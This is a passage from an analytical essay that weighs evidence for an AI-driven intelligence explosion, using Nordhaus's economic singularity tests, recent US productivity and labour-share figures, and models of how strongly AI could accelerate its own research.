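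| Failure of forecasts | Progress outruns careful forecasts again and again, by growing margins | Forecasts are too fast about as often as they are too slow |

A positive result would be stronger evidence in some tests than in others. Fast growth in the whole economy would be strong evidence, since ordinary progress very rarely produces it. Its absence is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because companies and governments need time to reorganise around new technology, even when laboratories make fast progress. Feedback strength and bottlenecks bear more directly on the mechanism but are harder to measure. The rate of AI progress is easier to measure but is weak evidence unless the inputs are also known.

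Forecasts can test Vinge's claim of unpredictability as well as the claim of acceleration. METR's estimate of a 1.9-times speed-up surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The hypothesis predicts that forecasts will be too low, but this is a single case, and the surprised forecasters now expect much faster progress. The case for a singularity will be stronger if progress outpaces the new forecasts too, but if it falls short of them, the 2026 miss will look like ordinary error.

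A forecast is most useful as a test if people agree beforehand on what would count as failure. The writer Freddie deBoer has bet $5,000 that the economy will remain normal for three years. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* lists some of the terms. Among other conditions, US unemployment must not exceed 18%, and employment in professional and business services must not fall by more than 35% from its February 2026 level. Nobody will be able to dispute whether those conditions were met. But the terms test for mass unemployment rather than acceleration, and they are so extreme that deBoer could win during an economic boom.

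## Whether the economy shows the signs

An approaching break in economic growth should show up in ordinary statistics long before unemployment reaches 18%. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015; journal version, 2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus derived seven signs of such a break from growth theory and looked for them in American data. He placed the singularity at the point where growth passes 20% a year, which would double output in under four years. On the trends he found, that point was a century or more away.

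Kendiukhov objects that Nordhaus does not separate growth that reaches infinity at a finite date from growth that only keeps speeding up. Growth in Nordhaus's main model eventually becomes double exponential, as in Kurzweil's. But the distinction matters little for Nordhaus's tests, because they look for the early part of the curve.

### Why cheaper computing need not speed up the economy

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, while the American economy kept growing by a few percent a year. Nordhaus's explanation is that people still need goods that computing can't replace, such as food, and that most production still needs labour, energy and materials. Cheap computing speeds up growth across the whole economy only if its share of what people buy, or of what firms use, keeps rising as its price falls.

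On the demand side, Nordhaus imagines an economy that makes only information and handicrafts. Productivity grows by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, so information keeps getting cheaper. If people respond by buying only a little more of it, handicrafts take up more and more of their spending, and overall growth sinks towards zero. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who studied it in the performing arts. If people buy so much more information that its share of spending rises, overall growth climbs towards 10%. Nordhaus calls this "Baumol's cost euphoria".

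The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which people increase their use of one thing relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above one, the cheaper good's share of spending rises. With an elasticity of 1.25, information's share would grow by 2.5% a year, so a share of 2% would become 2.6% after a decade. Computers' share of American consumption followed almost exactly that path after 2000. But in Nordhaus's example, a shift of this size raises consumption growth by only 0.06 percentage points over the whole decade.

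On the supply side, firms replace workers with information capital, such as computers and software. This substitution can lead to much faster growth because firms can use output to make more machines but not more workers.

### A numerical example of substitution

Suppose that capital earns 40% of income and workers earn the rest. "Effective capital" is the number of machines multiplied by how productive each one is. With a constant elasticity of substitution σ, output per worker is

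Y = (0.4 × K^ρ + 0.6)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is effective capital per worker, and both K and Y start at 1. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = K^0.4. Each cell below gives output per worker, followed by capital's share of income.

| Effective capital per worker | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the start | 2.2 (27%) | 2.5 (40%) | 2.9 (51%) |
| 100 times | 3.6 (17%) | 6.3 (40%) | 10.6 (63%) |
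| 1,000 times | 4.9 (11%) | 15.8 (40%) | 51 (73%) |

In the left-hand column, labour is a bottleneck, so output per worker never exceeds 7.7 times its starting level, however good the machines become. In the right-hand column, output per worker can grow without limit, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%.

Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth stays unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also soar, by 200% a year in year 80, because total output grows faster than workers' share of it shrinks. Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates in this simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes.

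The timing depends heavily on the elasticity. Growth in the simulation passes 20% a year when capital's share reaches about 80%. To raise that share from 40% to 80%, effective capital per worker has to increase almost 8,000-fold if the elasticity is 1.25, but only 36-fold if it is 2.

Chilarescu (2021), in *A production function with variable elasticity of substitution greater than one*, calls the size of the elasticity between capital and labour "much debated and still controversial", and cites a cross-country study that found values above one in richer countries and below one in poorer ones. Past values may also be a poor guide to the effects of AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that people and machines would switch from complements to substitutes once machines could do every essential task. Firms could then expand by adding only computers and robots,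 and output growth could rise towards 20–30% a year, the historical pace of Moore's law. Growiec and Prettner add that an elasticity just above one may not be enough for this acceleration, because the threshold depends on other features of the economy.

### The seven tests

| Quantity | If a singularity is approaching | What Nordhaus found in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on goods that are getting relatively cheaper | Their share of consumption rises | Their share fell slightly over 1929–2012 |
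| Productivity growth | It speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year over 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend |
| Capital's share of income | It rises towards 100% | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | It falls ever faster | It fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 |
| Capital stock relative to output | It rises rapidly | It fell in all three periods, by 0.2% a year in the last |
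| Information capital's share of all capital | It rises towards 100% | Intellectual property, including software, rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 |
| Real hourly pay | It grows ever faster | It grew by 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–2013 |

Productivity in the table is multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Only capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital moved as they would if a singularity were approaching. Nordhaus extended both trends and found that capital would earn 80% of income around 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

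The result for information capital is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the increase in its share between 1990 and 2012 came from research and development and other intellectual property, which are not computers replacing workers. Information-processing equipment and software together rose only from 5.2% of the capital stock to 5.3%. The consumption test may have been starting to be met, since spending shifted towards the goods that were getting cheaper between 1990 and 2013, but the shift was small enough to be chance.

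One commenter on *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, accepts the results as evidence against a singularity soon, but objects that they rest on a small amount of short-term data and a rather opinionated model. Based only on economic arguments of this kind, he would probably put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but he is far from ruling it out.

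### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Nordhaus meant his tests to be repeated as new data came in. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes output per hour every quarter, and *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (The Tribune, 2026) gives the latest figures, for July to September 2026. The next table compares them with earlier figures for the nonfarm business sector.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
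|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Start of 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.7% |
| Year to third quarter of 2025, as first reported | 1.9% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 3.6% |

US productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, but its growth has not kept speeding up. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* reports growth of 2.7% and dates the pickup to the beginning of 2023. That was weeks after the release of ChatGPT, too soon for firms to have reorganised around it, so something other than AI probably started the pickup. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts growth in the latest year at 2.1%, which is close to the American average since the late 1940s. In manufacturing, productivity has grown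 by only 0.3% a year since the end of 2019, according to the Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*.

Single quarters are too noisy to show a break in the productivity trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put annualised productivity growth at 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025, but growth over the whole year was 1.9%. In March the Bureau raised the quarterly figure to 5.2% after revising down its count of hours worked. The same release raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. That 0.2-point revision is more than a quarter of the total improvement over the previous cycle.

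Capital's share has continued to rise. Labour's share of output in nonfarm business was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reported a lower figure, which the Bureau must since have revised upwards. The remaining 47%, which includes capital's share, would reach 80% in about 70 years at Nordhaus's pace of 0.47 percentage points a year, close to his original date of 2100. This test is still positive, but labour's share began falling long before today's AI, and Nordhaus warned that housing and measurement errors might explain much of the change.

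Real hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year to the third quarter, half as fast as output per hour. This figure is only roughly comparable with Nordhaus's series, because he adjusted pay for the prices of what firms sell and the Bureau uses consumer prices, but it shows no sign of acceleration. Pay is an ambiguous test in any case, because the predicted effect on wages depends on the model. In Nordhaus's basic model, all workers gain as capital improves. In a variant where computers can fully replace unskilled workers, those workers' wages fall along with the price of computers, while skilled workers' wages soar.

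The quarterly productivity figures do not cover the price or composition of the capital stock. A boom in AI investment should raise information capital's share of that stock. But even if the boom had doubled the 2012 share of computing equipment and software, to 10.6%, nearly nine-tenths of American capital would still be of other kinds.

### An investment boom is not a productivity boom

The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* reported the 2025 jump in productivity alongside heavy business spending on AI. This does not show that the spending caused the jump, because investment can raise output without making anyone more productive. A new data centre counts as output when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it. Suppose spending on data centres rises from 1% to 2% of national output in one year. The increase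 adds at most one percentage point to growth that year, and less if some of the money goes on imported chips. If spending then stays at 2%, it adds nothing to growth the following year.

Output per hour is a better measure because building a data centre also takes hours of work. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% and hours worked at 0.1%, so nearly all of that quarter's growth came from higher output per hour.

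Output per hour can rise without better technology if workers have more equipment. Standard growth accounting calculates this contribution by multiplying the growth of capital per hour by capital's share of income. With a share of 47%, an extra two percentage points of annual growth in capital per hour adds almost one point to growth in output per hour. Multifactor productivity excludes this contribution, so if capital per hour grew over the past year, multifactor productivity grew by less than the 2.1% rise in output per hour.

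In Nordhaus's supply-side model, a singularity comes about through added capital. An investment boom therefore fits the hypothesis, but it also fits ordinary overbuilding by companies. If information capital kept earning a larger share of income as its quantity grew, that would favour the hypothesis, because overbuilding would reduce the returns on data centres.

### What the statistics could miss

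Technology companies have long argued that official figures miss much of the benefit of free and rapidly improving products. Nordhaus replies that businesses such as airlines, shops and banks bought 77% of American information technology in 2002, so any efficiency gains from it would appear in their measured output. He also points out that statisticians missed much of the value of indoor plumbing, antibiotics and electric light, so similar omissions today do not show that growth has sped up.

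Nordhaus's estimates of the gap are too low, though. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5% of national output. Nordhaus writes that understating productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year would understate total growth by 0.025 points, but 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points. For free internet services, he assumes that 245 million adults each spend half an hour a day online for personal purposes and gain $9 an hour from it. He puts the total at about $135 billion, but those inputs give about $400 billion, or roughly 0.1 points of growth a year over two decades. With both corrections, growth of 2.1% would become about 2.5%. That difference is noticeable, but the error would have to grow every year to hide an acceleration. The two tests that came out positive are largely unaffected by this problem because they use money values rather than quantities.

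The possibility that AI's economic gains are delayed is harder to dismiss. Growiec and Prettner describe a "J-curve", in which productivity stagnates or falls while firms reorganize their work around a new technology, then rises. Electricity is the usual precedent. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw their largest gains in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned them around individual electric motors. AI may spread faster because it runs on computers that firms already have, but hospitals, courts and building sites would still have to change how they work.

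Research inside AI laboratories could speed up sharply years before economic growth does. Statisticians generally value the research a company does for itself at what it costs. If an AI company's research went ten times as fast for the same money, the company's contribution to measured output would stay the same until it sold something better. Even if a sector that made up 0.5% of the economy doubled its sales in a year, it would add only half a percentage point to growth.

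Nordhaus expected the economy to give people ample warning of a singularity because he used a model in which capital improves by a steady 10% a year. If machines began to improve themselves faster and faster, the decades between the first signs and the take-off would shrink. His tests are good for detecting explosive economic growth, but they would not detect the early stages of an intelligence explosion.

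### How much growth would count

Growth of 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold, would be conclusive, but weaker evidence should appear first. In the United States, output per hour grew by about 3% a year between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, as firms adopted computers and the internet, and then grew more slowly. Another decade at 3% would show that AI is as useful as computers and the internet were. Growth of more than 5% a year for five years, other than in a recovery from recession, would be strong evidence of a break in the trend, because the American figures since 1947 include no such period. China has grown faster for longer, but largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

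Smaller changes in growth take longer to detect. If yearly growth typically strays from its trend by 1.5 percentage points, a rise in the trend from 2% to 3% takes about nine years to stand out at two standard errors. A rise to 5% could stand out within a year or two.

Steady growth of 5% a year would still be a single trend break. To show continuing acceleration, the growth rate would have to keep climbing, for instance from 3% to 5% to 8% over successive periods of three or four years. Waiting for four doublings is practical with AI benchmarks but not with economic output. At 5% a year, the first doubling would take about 14 years, and even if each later one took 30% less time than the one before, all four would take about 36 years.

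Continued economic growth of about 2% a year would be evidence against an intelligence explosion, and the longer it lasted, the stronger that evidence would be. Suppose the initial probability that an explosion began in 2026 is 5%. Because AI takes time to affect the economy, the chance of 2% growth through 2028 might be 80% if an explosion had begun, against 95% if progress is ordinary. Seeing that growth would lower the probability of an explosion only to about 4%. If the same growth lasted until 2036, the chances might be 15% and 80%, and the probability would fall to about 1%. These inputs are guesses, and someone who expects AI to spread slowly would choose closer figures for the two cases.

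Two more years of 2% growth would also be weak evidence about growth over the rest of the century. Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, considers whether economists can assume that the world economy will keep growing at about 3% a year until 2100. He accepts that a strong argument for this assumption would rule out explosive growth, but he finds none.

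## How strong the feedback from AI to AI research must be

Economic statistics would show an intelligence explosion late, so a more direct test is the strength of the feedback inside AI research. When AI software improves, it can do more research, but the next improvement is harder to find. An explosion requires the added research capacity to outweigh the added difficulty.

### The threshold for software alone

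Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does on a fixed stock of chips, and let L be the number of researchers. Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995, which in its simplest form is

dS/dt = c × L × S^(1 − β)

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly returns to research diminish. Each doubling of S takes 2^β times as much research as the one before. If β is 0, improvements never get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling takes twice as much research as the last.

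With a fixed number of researchers, L is a constant and the exponent p in the growth equation is 1 − β. Growth is hyperbolic only if β is negative, which means each discovery makes the next one easier. Bloom and colleagues found that discoveries made later ones harder in every field they examined.

If AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same chips. This raises the exponent by 1, to 2 − β, so growth is hyperbolic if β is below 1, meaning that each doubling of S takes less than twice as much research as the last.

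The next table compares the two cases, assuming that the first doubling takes 12 months in both.

| β | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling, fixed number of researchers | Second doubling, software does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 13.8 months | 6.9 months |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 17 months | 8.5 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 24 months | 12 months |
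| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 34 months | 17 months |

Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the output. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows for this by raising L to a power λ (lambda) of at most 1. The exponent with software researchers is then 1 + λ − β, so β has to be below λ to meet the threshold. AI might also do only part of the research. If 1% more AI labour raises total research effort by f%, then setting λ back to 1 gives an exponent of 1 + f − β, so f has to exceed β. With β at 0.5, AI would have to supply just over half of the effort.

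The ratio r in the report by Chan and colleagues is λ divided by β. If λ is 1, their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r correspond to a β between about 0.5 and 0.8, which is on the explosive side of the threshold. Other estimates put β at about 1, which is at the threshold.

### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

Software is only one way in which AI could add to its own workforce. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also count better chips, better technology in general, and the extra chips that a richer economy can buy. They find that growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if

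f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α) × β_A) > 1

Each f is AI's share of the work in one sector, in the sense that 1% more AI labour raises effort there by f%. The sectors are ordinary production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and research in the rest of the economy (A). Capital's share of income is α.

The formula is easiest to understand by following a 1% increase in AI labour around the loop. AI labour depends on the number and quality of chips and the efficiency of software. The 1% increase raises software research effort by f_S%, which eventually makes software f_S/β_S% better. Chips improve by f_H/β_H% in the same way. In ordinary production, the extra AI labour raises output by f_Y%. General technology improves by f_A/β_A%, which raises output by somewhat more, because a more productive economy also accumulates more machines and buildings. Dividing by 1 − α accounts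 for this. Higher output then pays for proportionally more chips. If these effects together add more than 1% to AI labour, the next round is larger than the first.

With the values that Davidson and colleagues use for β, the sectors differ greatly in how much they contribute:

| Where AI does the work | β | Contribution to the sum if AI did all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary production | none | 1 |
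| Software research | about 1 | about 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 |
| Other research | 3.1 | about 0.5 |

If AI did the same share of the work in every area, the sum would be about 7.5 times that share, so the threshold would be 13%. If AI worked only in software and hardware research, the threshold would be 1/6, or 17%, and in hardware research alone it would be 1/5, or 20%. In software research alone, the sum would be about 1 even with full automation, which would only just reach the threshold.

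These low thresholds depend mostly on the figure for hardware. A β of 0.2 means that each doubling takes about 15% more research than the last, close to the 14% in the history of Moore's law. If chips were now harder to improve, with a β of 0.4, the threshold for hardware alone would double to 40%, and the threshold for automation everywhere would rise to 20%. The condition also doesn't determine how soon growth would speed up. Just above the threshold, each doubling takes only slightly less time than the last, and better chips cannot add to the AI workforce until factories have made them.

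The same paper simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors, with progress calibrated to recent AI trends. The simulation reaches infinity within six years. In the condition above, software contributes 1 and the other three sectors together add about 0.33 (0.25 of it from hardware research), so a small amount of automation elsewhere is enough to push the total past the threshold. The six-year figure depends on software research being fully automated, so it is not a forecast from today's partly automated laboratories.

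### When each round takes a minimum time

In these equations, an improvement speeds up research as soon as someone makes it. In practice, developers have to train, test and install a new model before it can work on its successor. Ord's point about the time between generations applies here. If every round takes at least some minimum time, growth can be faster than exponential but stays finite at every date.

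In the earlier case with p = 1.5, the first doubling takes 12 months and the formula reaches infinity after 41 months. If improvements instead arrive only at the end of each three-month round, and progress in a round depends on the software available at its start, each round multiplies S by 1 + 0.146 × √S.

| Time since the start | S if improvements take effect at once | S with three-month rounds | The latest round multiplied S by |
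|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 1.8 | 1.18 |
| 24 months | 5.8 | 4.2 | 1.27 |
| 36 months | 68 | 15 | 1.47 |
| 48 months | formula has already reached infinity | 177 | 2.3 |
| 60 months | | 378,000 | 21 |

With the delay, the curve never reaches infinity and its steepest part comes about a year later. Growth is still fast, though, and a 378,000-fold improvement in five years would raise much the same worries about social effects.

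A real slowdown also requires a limit on how much developers can improve the software in one round. If no three-month round could more than double S, then from about month 45 S in the example would double every three months, growing 16-fold each year. Ord considers something like this quite plausible. He expects research to progress exponentially at human speed at first, accelerate while machines shorten the rounds, continue at a much faster exponential rate, and eventually level off. Over several years this would look like a single trend break, even though feedback had caused it.

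Ord's correction also means that rising growth rates in early data are not enough to infer an approaching infinity. A measure of AI that grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after would stay finite at every date if monthly growth kept rising by ten percentage points, though many people would call that early growth hyperbolic. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report the time between rounds.

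### Estimates of the loop as it is now

Davidson and colleagues calculate what would follow from a given amount of automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate how strong the loop is already. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even if staff, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. In their model of the software loop, this happens if the product of three effects exceeds 1:

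return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model to a given level of performance.

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% growth in research effort. If researchers do not duplicate each other's work, it equals 1/β. Cunningham and his co-authors take efficiency to have tripled every year while research effort also roughly tripled, which gives a return of 1. This agrees with the β of about 1 that Davidson and colleagues use for software.

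To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. Judging by past models, doubling the computing power used in training seems to add about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

There is almost no direct evidence on how much a more capable model adds to research effort, so the nine economists calculate how large that effect would have to be. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples, which adds about 7 ECI points. With a return of 1, maintaining the same pace then takes three times as much research effort, so each of the 7 points must raise effort by about 15%.

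For comparison, they look at Anthropic's models since February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released and studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. On these figures, the feedback loop has a strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

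Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9% is an average over the whole period. They think each step in capability has recently added more to research than earlier steps did, and the current value matters more than the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, the gain per point would have been about 17%, which is above the threshold.

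The result is just as sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. The paper collects several estimates, and the next table shows the result of the paper's formula for each, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Estimated yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied β | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 2.7 | 42% |
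| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 1.2 | 18% |
| 3 times (initial training) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 0.9 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 0.5 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the required gain falls to 7%, so the 9% from Anthropic's staff would already be enough. The loop would have to be almost five times as strong as it appears to be if the lowest estimate is right. The low estimates cover only initial training and omit later stages, where much recent progress has happened, so the bottom two rows are closer to what should go into the model. But one of those rows gives a required gain above 9% and the other gives one below it, so the calibration cannot establish which side of the threshold AI research is on.

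In a note for METR, where they work, two of the co-authors similarly call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Company spending offers a second way to estimate the missing effect. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the share spent on running AI systems for research indicates how much those systems contribute. Older studies imply that one extra ECI point is equivalent to 15–30% more running time. If the figure is 30%, running AI researchers would have to account for about half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold. If it is 15%, they would have to account for practically all of it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but without the starting share, outsiders cannot tell whether this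 brought it anywhere near half.

### Acceleration below the threshold

A feedback loop that cannot sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose that every 1% improvement leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on. The total is about 2.3%, so feedback would eventually more than double the pace that growing staff and computing power produce by themselves. Progress would become very slow if those inputs stopped growing, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration would continue.

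METR found that Anthropic has been improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, quotes METR's guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which a feedback loop with a strength of about 0.4 could produce. The finding supports the view that the feedback is real and already large, but it does not show that the loop's strength is above 1.

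Some observers also do not accept that AI is the main cause of the speed-up. METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. But Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to have grown even faster than its models' capabilities. If that spending explains more of the speed-up than METR thinks, the feedback loop is weaker.

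### Naam's lower estimate

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam concludes from current data that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.56 in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. Naam still expects AI to progress very fast by the standards of other technologies, and he admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

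Two plausible changes to the economists' inputs would produce a figure like his. In calculating their 9%, they assume that a gain in people's productivity raises total research effort equally. But experiments also need computing power, and by an estimate they cite, researchers' pay is only about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive multiplies the total by only about 1.6, or 3% per point. The loop is then about five times too weak. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. If the gain is twofold and people still account for a third of research effort, the loop is about eleven times too weak.

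Naam's range is therefore reasonable as an estimate of today's loop, in which people still do much of the work. It would be a much stronger claim about fully automated research. If a fully automated software loop were 5 to 10 times too weak, β would be 5 to 10, and each doubling would take between 32 and 1,000 times as much research as the last. None of the estimates above comes close to that. A loop that is far below the threshold now can reach it later just because AI takes over more of the research.

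METR's finding is also hard to reconcile with the low end of Naam's range. In the calculation above, a loop with a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the long-run pace of progress by only 11–25%. A sudden increase in AI research labour could raise it by more until diminishing returns offset the gain. If the present speed-up came from such an increase, it should fade unless newer models keep adding to research effort.

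Much of the disagreement therefore comes from asking different questions. Davidson and colleagues consider a future in which AI does a stated share of the work, and they include chips and the economy. Cunningham's main calculation covers software as it is today, and its answer depends largely on reported productivity gains. The remaining dispute is about β. Noahpinion describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This conclusion requires only that β be above 0, which is compatible with an explosion.

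The feedback may also become stronger or weaker as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will help with some parts of model development more than others. For instance, engineers might use AI to write more efficient code for each chip, but if existing code already uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double the chip's output. An acceleration driven by that kind of work would soon end unless AI also began to improve the other parts.

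The feedback loop also requires only the abilities that help AI research. Cunningham and his co-authors think an acceleration is more likely to start in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then improve rapidly at designing AI while improving more slowly at most other work, and this might have little visible effect on the economy.

### Testing for a self-sustaining loop

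One statistical test estimates p directly from a series of measurements. Taking logarithms of both sides of the growth equation gives

log(dS/dt) = log c + p × log S

An investigator measures S at regular intervals, calculates how fast it is changing, and plots the logarithm of that speed against the logarithm of S. The slope of the line is p. Repeating the calculation over a moving window, such as the latest two years, shows whether p is changing. If p is 1.5, the percentage growth rate should double each time S quadruples.

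A rolling estimate can distinguish a single trend break from hyperbolic growth. If growth switches from 12-month to 6-month doublings, the estimate rises above 1 while the window includes the switch, then falls back to 1. In hyperbolic growth, it stays above 1. Evidence for acceleration would therefore be a lower confidence limit that stays above 1 in several non-overlapping windows.

The estimate depends on the quality of the series, and calculating a rate of change magnifies measurement error. The estimate also depends on the scale, which investigators have to choose beforehand and justify. If ECI rises by the same number of points every year, p is 0 when measured in points but 1 on the exponential scale that Cunningham and colleagues use. Some scales are unsuitable altogether. METR's time horizon, which measures the longest tasks a model can complete, could go to infinity simply because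 a model had become perfectly reliable at that kind of task. Ord points out that such a model might still lack creativity or the ability to learn efficiently.

Even a well-measured p above 1 would not show that feedback was the cause, since faster growth in spending on chips could produce the same slope. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an eventual infinity, because the relationship could change beyond that range. A slope above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but how strong that evidence is depends on whether the conditions that produced the slope will last.

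Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes measuring the parts of the loop instead of the speed of progress. His "recursive reproduction number" resembles the number of people whom each patient infects in an epidemic:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is the recursive gain, how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of research if nothing held it back. χ, which he calls operational closure, is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and installation in a successor. σ, frontier hardening, is how much harder the same improvement makes the next one. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1, and die away if it is below 1.

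Suppose one unit of improvement could raise research productivity by 20%, half of that gain reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 15% harder. R is then 0.5 × 0.20 / 0.15, or 0.67. If the company improved its review process so that 80% of the gain reached the next system, R would rise to 1.07, crossing the threshold without any improvement in the model.

By the same reasoning, hiring more people or buying more chips can speed up progress without changing R in Burtsev's basic model. He concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-amplifying loop. A loop that has only just crossed the threshold might also be very hard to notice. If R is 1.05 and a development cycle takes six months, a small gain needs at least seven years to double through feedback. If R is 1.5, the gain could double in about ten months. Cycle length is therefore the fourth quantity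 he wants measured.

Measurements inside one company could still miss the threshold, because companies learn from each other. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 units at the other. The combined reproduction number is 1.1, so gains grow, although measurements inside either company would show only 0.7, below the threshold of 1.

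To fill the gaps in public data, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how much computing power they use to train new models, and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems. They also want to know what share of technical advances comes from AI. They propose a randomised trial to measure the most uncertain effect, that of greater AI capability on research productivity. On their central figures, a gain of 5% in research effort per ECI point would mean the loop had a third of the required strength, while a gain of 20% would put it well above the threshold.

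## Whether computing power and other shortages would stop it

Better AI software multiplies research labour, because the same chips can run more copies of an AI researcher. But AI research also needs data, time and computing power for experiments, and better software does not automatically supply more of these. If any of them stays scarce, a feedback loop that is strong at first can weaken.

### Left shoes without right shoes

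The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for left and right shoes, because a factory that makes 100 times as many left shoes but no more right shoes has no more pairs to sell. It is very high for gas and oil in a power station that can burn either, because more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

Suppose that research needs researchers (L) and computing power for experiments (K), with equal weight:

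research effort = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Both inputs start at 1, and computing power stays there. The table gives research effort as a multiple of its starting level.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Limit, however many researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 7.2 | about 270 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
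| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | none |

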